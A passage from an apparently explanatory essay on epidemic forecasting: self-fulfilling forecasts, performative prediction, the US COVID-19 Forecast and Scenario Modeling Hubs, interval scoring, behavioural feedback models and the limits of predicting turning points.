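| 500,000 | 45,000 |

If the forecaster announces the 500,000 deaths that would occur without any reaction, about 45,000 people die. If she corrects the forecast to 45,000 before anyone has acted, people relax and about 263,000 die. A forecast F comes true only if it equals g(F), the number of deaths that occur after F is announced. Setting F equal to g(F) gives F² + 50,000·F − 25,000,000,000 = 0, whose only positive solution is about 135,000.

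Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election predictions the same year, showed that under fairly general conditions there is a forecast that stays correct after people react to it. The argument is short for a single number such as total deaths, which must lie between zero and the size of the population. If the forecaster announces zero, the outcome is at least as high as the forecast. If she announces that everyone will die, the outcome is no higher than the forecast. If the outcome changes continuously with the announced number, without jumps, it must equal the forecast for at least one number in that range. When a forecast contains several numbers, such as deaths in each region, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which a continuous map from a suitable set into itself leaves at least one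 point where it was.

The continuity assumption can fail because governments often act on thresholds. Suppose a government imposes a lockdown whenever the forecast exceeds 100,000 deaths, and that 20,000 people die with a lockdown and 300,000 without one. A forecast of 100,000 or fewer is then followed by 300,000 deaths, and a higher forecast by 20,000, so no forecast comes true.

If the forecaster knows only that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 50,000 and 150,000, the average outcome changes continuously with the forecast. A forecast of about 116,000 is then correct on average, since it gives a 66% chance of a lockdown. But the death toll will be either 20,000 with a lockdown or 300,000 without one, so the forecast will be far off in either case. A useful forecast has to give both outcomes and their probabilities.

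The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the right number. If the forecaster in the first example thinks people react half as strongly as they actually do, and so uses 100,000 instead of 50,000 in the formula, she will announce 179,000 deaths, and 109,000 people will die. Errors of this size are likely early in an epidemic, because the data contain little information about how people react.

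Uncertainty can leave no correct prediction to publish. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a model of markets. He found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

### Correcting the forecast by trial and error

A forecaster who does not know how people will react could publish a forecast, see what happens, and adjust. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues study this process for machine-learning models in *Performative Prediction* (2020), where they call reflexive predictions "performative". In one of their examples, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model, the new data reflect the interest rates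 it set using the old model.

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on that model's predictions. A model θ* is performatively stable if

θ* = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ*)

where ℓ measures the error of a prediction and Z is a data point. In words, no other model would have fitted better the data that the use of this model produced. Retraining therefore gives the same model back. In the invented example, 135,000 is the stable forecast.

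Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on a stable model if the error measure is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough, and if a small change in the model causes a small enough change in the data. Without these conditions, retraining may never converge.

Both results are possible in the invented example if the epidemic returns every year and the forecaster always announces last year's deaths. If the first forecast is 500,000, annual deaths are 45,000, 262,000, 80,000, 192,000 and 103,000, and they gradually approach 135,000. If people react more abruptly, so that F/50,000 is squared in the formula, a forecast of exactly 100,000 would still come true. But if the first forecast is 90,000, annual deaths are 118,000, 76,000, 151,000 and 50,000, and they eventually swing between about 5,000 and 495,000.

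Trial and error requires the same situation to recur, and Perdomo and colleagues assume that D, which describes how outcomes respond to predictions, never changes. A bank with thousands of similar borrowers roughly meets these conditions, but the first wave of a new virus happens only once. Forecasters can learn from week to week during that wave, although immunity, policy and fatigue change people's reactions in the meantime.

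A stable model can have a larger error than an unstable one. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the prediction. Suppose a coin would land heads 70% of the time if predictions had no effect, and this chance rises by a fifth of a percentage point for each point the prediction is above 50%. Predicting 75% is stable, because the chance then becomes 75%. Yet the average squared error is lower for a prediction of 83%, which raises the true chance to only 77%. The higher prediction makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the overestimate adds.

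If each point predicted instead lowers the true chance by a fifth of a point, predictions partly defeat themselves. By the same algebra, a forecaster gets the lowest error by understating the chance, predicting 64% when the true chance is then 67%. A forecaster judged only by squared error can therefore have a reason to predict too high or too low, even without considering public health.

### Whether to exaggerate

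In the invented example, the accurate forecast leads to about 90,000 more deaths than the alarming one. Record and Pershing found a similar asymmetry in a simulated epidemic. They adapted the SIR model so that the contact rate fell gradually, at an adjustable speed, towards a level that depended on how severe the epidemic appeared. In one version people reacted to current infections, and in the other to a forecast of the peak, which the model kept updating, assuming the current contact rate would last.

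With Record and Pershing's parameter values, reacting quickly to current infections lowered the peak by about 8%, and reacting to the forecast lowered it by about 12%. Because the forecast gave people more time, a population that took about ten time units to change its habits gained most of the possible benefit by watching the forecast, but almost nothing by watching current infections. Record and Pershing then multiplied the forecast by factors from 0.4 to 1.6. Forecasts that were too high lowered the peak further, and forecasts that were too low raised it, unless people reacted so slowly that the forecast made little difference.

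They conclude that accuracy is only one part of a forecast's performance, and ask whether it is better to publish an accurate forecast if a more dire one would save more people. They cannot answer this with their model, because in it a higher forecast always produces more caution, no matter how often earlier forecasts were too high, and caution has no downsides.

People who have heard a false alarm may believe less of the next one. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), a survey of the field, describes later work in which inaccurate predictions reduce trust and so change how people respond. Suppose that in the invented example, people hear a forecast of 500,000 deaths, see 45,000, and then treat the forecaster's next number as if it were a tenth as large. In a second, equally dangerous epidemic, they respond to a forecast of 500,000 as they would have to one of 50,000, and 250,000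 people die. That makes 295,000 deaths over both epidemics, compared with 270,000 if both forecasts had been accurate. If people instead treat the second forecast as if it were half as large, only 83,000 die in the second epidemic, and the total is 128,000. So the loss of trust is a good argument against exaggeration only if the loss is severe.

A better argument is that caution also does harm. Ferguson warned the Prime Minister's office on 10 March that massive social distancing and shutdowns "could be worse than the disease". Anyone weighing that harm needs to know how many deaths to expect. A forecaster who expects 135,000 but reports 500,000 makes the government's decision for it while appearing only to inform it.

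Birch calls advice "normatively light" if it describes what each option would lead to and "normatively heavy" if it recommends one. He thinks scientists may give heavy advice in a grave emergency. Report 9 gave heavy advice openly when it called suppression the only viable strategy, and readers could disagree with that recommendation while accepting the numbers. A forecaster who inflates a projection is also making a recommendation, but readers cannot recognise it as one.

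Van Basshuysen and colleagues also reject exaggeration, although they want models to get credit for good effects. They argue that the effects of publishing a model may count when judging it afterwards, but not when building or choosing one, and they call breaking this rule "wishful modelling". They would rather modellers included the public's reaction in the calculation, which leads back to the forecast of 135,000 and its higher death toll.

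A forecaster can honestly publish the larger number next to her forecast of what she expects. In the example, 500,000 is a correct projection of what would happen if nobody reacted. Ferguson similarly defends the no-measures scenario in Report 9, arguing that without it nobody could estimate the benefit of acting. He adds that the scenario was probably too optimistic, because its fatality rates assumed that patients would get hospital treatment. Some readers will still mistake such a projection for a forecast, as many did in March 2020, so the number always has to be accompanied by the assumption that nobody reacts.

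Playing down the danger is the same fault as exaggerating it. Ferguson recalls significant concern in government in early March about appearing alarmist, and says the public did not hear clearly how large the threat was until about 16 March. On 13 March, SAGE advised explaining openly where the greatest risks lay, even before any government measures. In the invented example, 263,000 people die after a forecaster announces a projection of 45,000 deaths to keep people calm.

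## How far ahead forecasts worked, and whether modelling behaviour helped

A forecaster in 2020 had to predict how the virus would spread, how people would react to it and, to some extent, how they would react to the forecast itself. From April 2020, dozens of teams in the United States submitted forecasts to a public archive before the outcomes were known. Researchers have since used the archive to measure how quickly accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead, and whether models that included people's reactions did better.

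### The Forecast Hub

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, an archive of forecasts, with a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. By May 2022 it held over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Teams could use any method and any data.

Each week, a team could submit forecasts of deaths, cases or hospital admissions, usually for each of the next four weeks. Each forecast was a list of quantiles, 23 for deaths and 7 for cases, according to *Chimeric forecasting*, a paper on combining computer models with human judgement. If a team's 97.5% quantile for weekly deaths is 1,300, the team thinks there is a 97.5% chance of 1,300 deaths or fewer that week. The range from the 2.5% to the 97.5% quantile is the team's 95% interval.

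The Hub combined the submissions into an ensemble. For case forecasts, the ensemble's value at each quantile was the median of all the models' values. If three models have upper limits of 1,200, 1,300 and 5,000, the ensemble's upper limit is 1,300, so one extreme model has little effect. However, the ensemble will still miss a turn in the epidemic if most of the models miss it.

The Hub also ran a baseline model for comparison. The model's central forecast was always the latest week's count, and its intervals reflected how much the counts had changed from week to week.

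Teams were supposed to submit unconditional forecasts, which allow for every way that policy and behaviour might change, while a separate Scenario Modeling Hub collected conditional projections. But Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) note in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* that most models assumed a particular course for policies and behaviour. Evaluators therefore scored many conditional projections as forecasts.

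### Scoring a range of outcomes

A forecast in the form of a range can fail by missing the outcome, or by being so wide that it is useless. The weighted interval score (WIS) penalises both. Take an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, so that α is 0.2 for an 80% interval. If the outcome is y, the interval's score is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α)·(distance by which y falls outside the interval)

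The first term is the width of the interval. The second is zero if the interval contains y, and otherwise grows with the size of the miss. A miss costs more when α is small, because a forecaster who claims 95% confidence should rarely miss. The WIS combines the scores of K intervals with the error of the median forecast, m:

WIS = [½·|y − m| + the sum of (α/2)·IS over all K intervals] / (K + ½)

A forecast with a median and no intervals simply scores its absolute error. Lower scores are better.

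Suppose two forecasters both expect 1,000 deaths next week. One gives an 80% interval of 950 to 1,050, and the other gives 700 to 1,300.

| Deaths that occur | WIS of the narrow forecast | WIS of the wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1,020 | 13 | 47 |
| 1,250 | 223 | 123 |

With 1,250 deaths, the narrow interval misses by 200. Its score is 100 + 10 × 200 = 2,100, and the WIS is (125 + 210)/1.5, or 223. The narrow forecast gains 33 points with 1,020 deaths and loses 100 with 1,250. If these were the only possible outcomes, it would have the better average only if 1,020 deaths occurred more than three quarters of the time. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting the uncertainty she actually has.

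Scores rise with the number of deaths, so evaluators usually report a relative WIS, in which the baseline model scores 1. A model with a relative WIS of 0.8 has 20% less error than the baseline on comparable forecasts.

### Deaths were easier to forecast than cases

Cramer and colleagues evaluated 28 models of weekly US deaths over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. The ensemble had the best relative WIS, 0.61. Its 95% intervals contained the outcome 90% of the time, and it was the only model to beat the baseline in every state and territory. It rarely gave the best forecast for a particular place and week, but it ranked in the top half of the models more than three quarters of the time. The 28 models included the baseline, and nine of the others did no better than it.

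Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. The baseline's error grew even faster, so more models beat it at four weeks (19) than at one week (11). For the two teams that regularly forecast 20 weeks ahead in every state, error at 20 weeks was 2.9 to 4 times the error at one week. Most of the added penalty at long range came from forecasts that were too low, because the models did not allow enough for the chance of a new surge.

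The models tended to predict too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of the outcomes.

Deaths follow infections by roughly three weeks. When a forecast is made, most of the infections behind the next two weeks' deaths have already happened, and many have already appeared in the case counts. Good forecasts of deaths one or two weeks ahead therefore do not show that anyone could predict behaviour. Changes in behaviour after the forecast date begin to affect deaths only towards the end of a four-week forecast.

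Case forecasts don't have this advantage, because a case report follows infection much sooner than a death does. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts and found much poorer results. Only seven of 22 models beat the baseline for states. In November 2020, at the start of the winter wave, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes even one week ahead. The same happened as cases rose in the Delta and Omicron waves. In the last set of case forecasts that the CDC posted, in December 2021, case numbers in most places fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon.

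Lopez and colleagues also sorted the weeks by whether cases were rising, peaking, falling or at a low point. Confident forecasts of an increase were most common at the peak, when growth was about to end. While cases were rising or falling quickly, the baseline, which predicted no change, outscored most teams because its intervals were wider.

Behaviour explains only part of these failures. A new variant drove the Omicron wave, and no response function would have predicted it. Still, few teams tried to predict behaviour. Only three of the 26 case models assumed that social distancing or similar habits would change during the forecast period, and just one of those three beat the baseline for both the states and the nation.

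### What the better long-range models had in common

Forecasts more than a month ahead depend mainly on infections that have not happened yet, so modelling people's reactions should help most at that range. Rahmandad and colleagues tested this on 490,210 Hub forecasts of weekly deaths, which came from 61 models, looked up to 20 weeks ahead, and were dated from April 2020 to March 2021. They classified each model by its method, then compared errors for the same place, date and horizon so that teams gained no advantage from forecasting only easy weeks.

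The average error grew by about 8% for each extra week. Compounded, that would make the error at 20 weeks 4.3 times the error at one week, slightly above the range that Cramer and colleagues found. But the error rose by 76% between one and four weeks, or about 21% a week, so it must have grown quickly at first and slowly later. This fits Cramer and colleagues' finding of no clear difference in accuracy between 8 and 20 weeks. If deaths grew at a fixed rate, the error would keep growing exponentially. It would level off if people's reactions stopped deaths from climbing or falling indefinitely, but it would also level off for a model that always forecast a typical number of deaths.

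About half of the modelling groups used mechanistic models, mostly variants of SEIR. Another 38% fitted curves, regressions or machine-learning models to the data without representing infection. These curve-fitting models did better than ordinary mechanistic ones up to four or five weeks ahead, but worse beyond that. A flexible curve follows the recent trend closely but can continue it too far, because it lacks the constraint in mechanistic models that new infections come from infectious people meeting susceptible ones.

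Mechanistic models that reset their counts of exposed and infectious people to match the latest data before projecting did best on average at every horizon. For example, if an SEIR model started in March has drifted to 30,000 infectious people by August, when the data suggest 20,000, its forecast will start 50% too high unless someone corrects it. Only 9% of the models did this reset, and the teams that did may have been more skilled in other ways.

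IHME and a project called YYG produced two of the most accurate long-range models. IHME had by then replaced its bell curve with a transmission model. In its "most likely" scenario, restrictions came into force in a place when projected deaths crossed 8 per million per day, or 80 deaths a day in a state of 10 million people, and ended when deaths fell back. This rule is a response function for governments, with a single abrupt step. It prevented the model from projecting a wave that grew unchecked, which the bell curve had avoided only by assuming that every wave was nearly over. But IHME's uncertainty intervals were still too narrow. In Cramer and colleagues' evaluation, its 95% intervals contained only 59% of the outcomes up to four weeks ahead.

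Since the Hub's models differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of behaviour, Rahmandad and colleagues built SEIRb and removed one feature at a time. The model's transmission rate is

β = β0·w/(1 + α·f)^γ

Here w is an adjustment for the weather, f is the recent death rate as people perceive it after a delay, and γ (not the recovery rate in the SEIR equations) sets how steep the reaction is. The researchers fitted the model separately to each state on 46 dates, using only data available before each date, and projected 20 weeks ahead. SEIRb did not include vaccines, variants, age groups or mobility data.

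It nevertheless had lower errors than the median of all the models, and ranked second for forecasts more than five weeks ahead. Without the weather, it did somewhat worse, especially at long range. Without the reset, it did worse only for forecasts up to eight weeks ahead. Without the reaction to deaths, it did worse than most of the individual models in the Hub.

That last result is the main evidence that modelling behaviour improves forecasts, but the comparison is lopsided. The version without feedback has to describe a year of waves with a β that changes only with the weather, which no competent team would have tried by late 2020. Real teams re-estimated transmission every few weeks, then assumed it would stay the same or drift towards some trend. Removing the feedback therefore shows that the model needs some way to vary transmission. SEIRb's high ranking is better evidence that a response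 function is a good way to do so, although half of the models stopped at four weeks, leaving few to compare with SEIRb beyond that.

Rahmandad and colleagues warn that they designed SEIRb after the fact and may have benefited from hindsight without noticing. For instance, they already knew that the epidemic had come in waves. They add that the states' epidemics were linked, so a model that happened to get the autumn 2020 peak right would score well in dozens of places at once. The nearly half a million forecasts, which all cover one country's first year of the epidemic, therefore provide far fewer independent tests.

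### Why the reaction is hard to measure early

Even a forecaster who had SEIRb in April 2020 would have needed a value for α, the strength of people's reaction to deaths. When deaths are at 0.05 per million per day, that reaction lowers transmission by 2.4% if α is 0.5 and by 4.8% if α is 1. Nobody could detect that difference in noisy data from a new epidemic. Yet with the R0 of 2.4 used throughout, growth stops at 2.8 deaths per million per day if α is 0.5 and at 1.4 if α is 1. Forecasters can estimate α from the data only once enough people have died to make others change their habits, roughly when the first wave peaks.

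Modellers call a parameter identifiable if the data can determine its value. Osi and Ghaffarzadegan used artificial epidemics to show that α is not identifiable before the first wave, and measured how much this worsened forecasts. They fitted models to the first 60, 120 or 365 days of each epidemic and projected deaths for the following year. The table shows the total error, scaled so that SEIRb's error when fitted to 60 days is 100.

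| Data available | SEIRb, fitted to deaths | SEIRb, fitted to deaths and contacts | SEIR without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 100 | 92 | 89 |
| 120 days | 64 | 21 | 193 |
| 365 days | 18 | 18 | 64 |

After 60 days, the model that had generated the data gave slightly worse projections than the model that left out behaviour. At 120 days, adding contact data reduced the error by two thirds, because contacts showed people's reaction directly, while deaths reflected it only weeks later. After a year, death counts were enough without contact data. Real forecasters would do worse, since they have neither the correct model nor perfect counts of deaths and contacts.

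### With and without mobility data

During the pandemic, most modellers who included behaviour took it from mobile phone data instead of calculating it within the model. In *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data*, Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani compared that approach with two kinds of feedback model on the first wave in nine places: Bogotá, Chicago, Jakarta, London, Madrid, New York, Rio de Janeiro, Santiago de Chile and the South African province of Gauteng.

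All three were SEIR models with age groups. The first reduced contacts according to Google's mobility data. A 40% fall in movement cut contacts to 0.6 × 0.6, or 36% of normal, because both people in a meeting have to be out. The second added a group of cautious people who were less likely to catch the virus. People joined this group faster when yesterday's deaths were high, and left it as more of the population behaved normally. The third multiplied transmission by a factor that fell as yesterday's deaths or total deaths so far rose.

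In forecasts up to four weeks ahead, the mobility model had the best median score in six places, and the model with the cautious group had the best in the other three. When Gozzi and colleagues pooled all the forecasts, the model with the cautious group scored slightly better, with a median relative WIS of 0.64, compared with 0.67 for the mobility model and 0.83 for the formula. It beat the baseline in nearly 70% of its forecasts, and the mobility model did so in 60%. So a model can forecast deaths about as well without mobility data as with them.

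Real data on movement added little, partly because forecasters have only past data, so the mobility model had to assume that people would keep moving about as they had in the latest week. Movement also tracks infection only loosely. In Bogotá and Gauteng, it fell early in 2020 because of alarm about the pandemic elsewhere, so the mobility model estimated that Rt had dropped below 1 while local cases and deaths were still rising.

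The comparison uses death counts from years later, with corrections that no forecaster had at the time. This probably makes all three models look more accurate than they would have then, to a similar degree. The more serious problem is that models with similar fits could imply different things about the disease itself. These are the results for Santiago, with the last column calculated from the simple formula 1 − 1/R0.

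| Model | Average error of fit, as a share of mean weekly deaths | R0 (90% interval) | Herd immunity threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility data | 24% | 4.20 (3.96–4.42) | 76% |
| Cautious group | 25% | 1.87 (1.69–2.04) | 47% |
| Formula based on deaths | 32% | 1.77 (1.59–1.97) | 44% |

A likely reason is that a model's R0 has to offset the amount of caution the model assumes. If mobility data imply that contacts have fallen to 36% of normal while deaths are still rising, R0 must be high. An R0 of 4.2, for example, then gives a reproduction number of about 1.5 (4.2 × 0.36). A model that assumes people have so far cut contacts by only 20% produces the same growth with an R0 of 1.87.

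As far as Gozzi and colleagues could tell, the data were enough to determine the parameters within each model, so the intervals are narrow. They are misleading, though, because they leave out the possibility that the model is wrong. The models' disagreement about R0 in Santiago hardly matters for a forecast of next month's deaths, but it matters a great deal for estimating what would happen if everyone there went back to normal. In London, the three estimates of R0 were closer together, between 2.4 and 2.8.

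### Forecasting models of 2026

Three papers from 2026 build behaviour into the forecasting model in different ways. Hong and colleagues, who derive caution from payoffs, fitted their model to 120 days of hospital data from each of four US states. They then tested its infection forecasts for the next 60 and 90 days against data not used in the fitting. In Texas, Arizona and California, its typical error was 31% to 56% lower than that of a seasonal SEIR model without behaviour. There was no clear gain in Colorado, because the assumed winter rise in transmission was enough to produce a second wave.

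As with SEIRb, the comparison model was weak. In the three states where including behaviour helped, the model without it forecast a rapid decline and missed the second wave entirely. The paper does not test a forecast that infections stay at their latest level, which would have been harder to beat. The researchers also chose the date of each state's seasonal peak, from 20 December in Colorado to 20 February in Texas and Arizona. A forecaster in mid-2020 had little basis for choosing such dates for a new virus.

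Mao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*, replaced the response function with a language model. They started with diaries in which French people had recorded their contacts before the pandemic. For each diary, they gave the language model the person's age, the current restrictions and the state of the epidemic, and asked which contacts would still take place. Those contacts determined transmission in an epidemic model, and the researchers included its projected hospital admissions in the next week's question.

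Before the pandemic, people averaged 12.7 contacts a day. Three language models gave estimates of 3.2 to 3.7 for the first French lockdown, close to the 3.4 estimated from mobility data. Their estimates for the second lockdown varied more, from 4.0 to 5.8.

Mao and colleagues then used one of them, GPT-4o mini, to forecast hospital admissions from 13 starting dates in autumn 2020. One week ahead, it did no better than a standard statistical method. Two to four weeks ahead, it had about half the error of a model that held contacts at the latest level estimated from mobility data. Its average WIS over all horizons was 1,298, compared with 2,443 for the mobility model.

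The worst forecasts were those made just before the second lockdown. The language model's forecasts assumed that restrictions would not change, so when they tightened, the forecasts overestimated contacts by 50% four weeks ahead. The model could predict behaviour under given rules but could not predict the rules. IHME's threshold of 8 deaths per million was a crude attempt to do so. When Mao and colleagues supplied the restrictions that France actually adopted, the average error was 22% at four weeks, but the output was then a projection conditional on policy.

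Hindsight is a particular problem here because GPT-4o mini was trained on text written after 2020, which may describe how the French behaved that autumn. Mao and colleagues removed the dates and described the disease only as a feverish respiratory infection. The results hardly changed when they named the episode openly. This similarity is reassuring only if the model had not identified the pandemic from the disguised description. A clean test would need an epidemic that began after the model's training ended. The study also covered only one wave in one country, which is very little evidence.

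*SL-BiLEM* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network to learn the response function from case data, but requires that caution never fall as danger rises and that it change only gradually from day to day. These limits are meant to keep the network from learning patterns that fit a few weeks of data but make no sense as human behaviour. Separate factors represent government policy and news coverage.

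The model was tested on three small datasets, covering two weeks on the *Diamond Princess* cruise ship, two weeks of influenza at a British boarding school in 1978, and COVID-19 in an Illinois school district. It had the lowest error on the first two, although on the ship its lead over an ordinary neural network was smaller than the margin of error. In Illinois, it did slightly worse than an SEIR model with a single rule that people cut transmission once cases pass a threshold.

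An artificial experiment by Wang and colleagues gives better evidence of why the structure might help. They trained several models on data with only mild restrictions, then tested them on a sudden strict lockdown. The ordinary network had been the most accurate under familiar conditions, but its error rose by 1,142%, compared with 53% for their model. Part of that advantage comes from their model's explicit term for policy, which the network lacked. The error of an SEIR model that simply cut transmission when the lockdown began rose by 120%, so the learned reaction seems to have helped too.

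### Whether anyone can forecast a turning point

In *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast* (2020), Castro and colleagues argued that forecasters could not have succeeded at the hardest part of their task. Rahmandad and colleagues summarise the reason as exponential growth combined with chance. If that is right, better models of behaviour can improve forecasts only to a limited extent, because turning points could not be forecast precisely even if people never changed their habits.

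The simple model partly supports this. In the earlier example, ten infectious people started an epidemic with an R0 of 2.4, and one fewer contact per day made it about three times smaller after a month. In a city of a million where nobody changes their behaviour, the same difference delays the peak only from about day 42 to day 48, because the date depends on the logarithm of the growth needed. The uncertainty of March 2020 makes the date much harder to predict. Going from ten infectious people to 22% of the city takes over 14 doublings, which is about 43 days if cases double every three days and 72 if they double every five.

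The argument is strongest when Rt is close to 1. Suppose a lockdown has brought Rt down to between 0.97 and 1.03, with six days between successive infections. After eight weeks, cases could be anywhere from a quarter lower to a third higher. The data available at the time are not enough for a forecaster to distinguish these values, so she cannot know whether the peak has passed. People's reactions tend to keep Rt in this range, which makes turning points harder to date. They also make mistakes less serious, because cases change slowly when Rt is near 1.

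Chance also limits precision when few people are infected. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* analyses outbreaks that are bound to die out because each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Even a forecaster who knew the true rates could not predict the size of these outbreaks well. When the reproduction number is above about 0.41, the standard deviation of the final size is larger than the average. In a national epidemic with thousands of new infections a day, this randomness mostly averages out. Forecasters are still uncertain about the growth rate and about shocks that affect everyone, such as a new variant.

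Turning points were also hard to forecast for Zika in Brazil in 2015 and 2016, even though mosquitoes spread the virus and human contacts mattered less. In *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, estimates of the epidemic's final size stabilised only once the data extended slightly past the turning point. It helped to know that mosquitoes become scarce from May, which meant the turning point was likely to come before then. A good estimate of how people react could help in the same way for COVID-19, by indicating the level of deaths at which growth will stop, even if the date remains uncertain.

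Rahmandad and colleagues respond to Castro's group by citing the Hub's record, in which the best models beat a baseline that assumed constant deaths at every horizon up to 20 weeks. They found that the advantage stopped growing after 12 weeks, which suggests a limit to what long-range forecasts can achieve. Their result does not contradict the claim about turning points, because most weeks are not turning points, so a model can have a low average error while missing the date of every peak by weeks. The Hub's forecasts were least accurate around turning points.

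Cramer and colleagues caution against judging models only on the weeks when the trend turned sharply, even though hospitals most need a warning then. A forecaster who predicted a sharp turn every week would be right whenever one came, and the test would leave out all her false alarms from other weeks.

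## From one forecast to a set of scenarios

Most Forecast Hub forecasts stopped at four weeks, but a government ordering vaccine for the autumn, or a hospital hiring nurses for the winter, needs some idea of the epidemic several months ahead. Epidemic forecasts are usually reliable for a few generations of transmission at best, according to *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs* (Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues, 2024). With six days between successive infections, that means three or four weeks. After that, changes in policy, behaviour or the virus can alter the growth rate, and forecasters rarely have good grounds for saying how likely each change is.

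A forecaster can still average over everything that might happen, but the resulting range is often too wide to use, and it doesn't separate out the part that officials control. An official deciding how much to spend on a vaccination campaign needs separate projections for a campaign that goes well and one that goes badly.

IHME moved from a single forecast to a set of scenarios during 2020. Reiner, Barber and colleagues (2020) write in *Modeling COVID-19 scenarios for the United States* that simple statistical models were sufficient until states began to lift restrictions, which is more favourable to the bell curve than its record supports. The October 2020 paper projected total US deaths by the end of February 2021 under several scenarios. The projected total was 1.05 million if states kept lifting restrictions, and 511,000 if each state brought them back for six weeks whenever deaths passed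 8 per million per day. If 95% of people also wore masks in public, it was 382,000.

### How the Scenario Modeling Hub works

In December 2020, academic and government researchers set up the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub to make such projections with many models at once. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) assesses the 14 rounds that the hub released between February 2021 and November 2022. Each round covered weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths, nationally and by state, over the next 12 to 52 weeks.

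A round starts with questions from health agencies. The hub's coordinators work with the agencies and the modelling teams to turn these into scenarios. This took a median of about a month, according to Runge and colleagues. In nearly every round, the coordinators picked two factors and set each at two levels, which gives four scenarios. A factor can be a decision, such as whether to vaccinate young children, or an uncertainty, such as how easily a new variant spreads. For an uncertain factor, the coordinators usually try to choose one level below the real value and one above it.

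Two factors are few for an epidemic, but each additional factor with two levels doubles the number of scenarios. Five factors would require 32 scenarios, which teams could hardly run in time and few officials would read.

Four to nine teams then run their own models under all four scenarios. Most of the models are compartmental, like SEIR, and two simulate individuals. The coordinators fix some assumptions for everyone, such as how well vaccines work, and leave others to the teams. The hub combines the results for each scenario.

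Runge and colleagues compare scenarios to treatments in an experiment. If a team changes only vaccination between two runs of its model, the difference between the runs is the model's estimate of the effect of vaccination. That difference may be more accurate than either run's total, because some errors affect both runs equally.

### A round from spring 2021

In March 2021, the CDC was weighing how strongly to promote vaccination and how strongly to promote precautions such as masks and distancing. Vaccination was moving quickly, but cases were rising in several states as the more transmissible Alpha variant spread and governments relaxed restrictions. *Modeling of Future COVID-19 Cases, Hospitalizations, and Deaths* (Borchering, Viboud and colleagues, 2021) describes the hub's fourth round, which addressed this question for April to September.

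The two factors were vaccination and the use of NPIs. Each scenario used either all of the high values for the vaccination assumptions in the table or all of the low ones.

| Factor | Assumption | Optimistic level | Pessimistic level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | First doses of two-dose vaccines per month | 50 million | 45 million |
| Vaccination | Doses of the one-dose vaccine per month | 10–20 million | 5 million |
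| Vaccination | Protection against symptoms after two doses | 95% | 85% |
| Vaccination | Highest coverage in any group | 90% | 75% |
| NPIs | Fall in NPI use between March and September | 50% | 80% |

NPI use here includes both government orders and what people did. Each team estimated the level of NPI use in March, then lowered it in a straight line from April. For example, a team that estimated that NPIs were cutting transmission by 40% in March would assume a 20% cut in September in the optimistic scenarios and an 8% cut in the pessimistic ones. All four scenarios assumed that Alpha was 50% more transmissible than earlier strains.

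Six teams ran the four scenarios with data up to 27 March. In all of them, projected cases rose through May and fell sharply by July. Projected weekly deaths peaked in May at between 7,000 and 11,100, depending on the scenario. Low vaccination combined with a steep fall in precautions gave the worst results in every model, and keeping up precautions helped more when vaccination was low. Borchering and colleagues concluded that even a moderate decline in precautions could undo some of the gains from vaccination for two or three months.

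The CDC published these results on 14 May, when national cases, admissions and deaths were already stable or falling. Howerton and colleagues later found that the round had projected a wave that was too large and too long.

### Averaging numbers or averaging probabilities

To combine the six models, Borchering and colleagues took the median of their values at each quantile, as the Forecast Hub did. At about that time, the Scenario Modeling Hub adopted a different main method, the linear opinion pool, which averages probabilities:

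F(x) = [F₁(x) + F₂(x) + … + Fₙ(x)]/n

Here Fᵢ(x) is the probability that model i gives to an outcome of x or less.

The choice between averaging models' quantiles and averaging their probabilities matters most when the models disagree. Suppose one model gives a 95% interval of 100 to 300 deaths and another gives 700 to 900. Averaging their quantiles produces an interval of 400 to 600, a range to which both models assign very low probability. Averaging their probabilities produces an interval from just over 100 to just under 900. Averaging quantiles makes sense if the models are imperfect measurements of the same thing, so that their errors cancel. Averaging probabilities suits models that represent different ideas about how the epidemic works, when only one may be right. Howerton and colleagues decided that their models were better described as different ideas about the epidemic.

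Averaging the models' probabilities can produce a very wide distribution, so the hub first drops the highest and lowest probability at each value of the outcome. If six models give a 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 24% chance of more than 10,000 deaths, the plain average is 5%, but the trimmed average is 1.5%. A single pessimistic model therefore has little influence on the extremes, which is a drawback if that model is right.

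### Wrong assumptions or wrong models

When a projection misses, either its assumptions did not come true or the model was wrong about what would follow from them. Howerton and colleagues tried to isolate the second kind of error by scoring only the scenarios and weeks in which the assumptions were close to reality.

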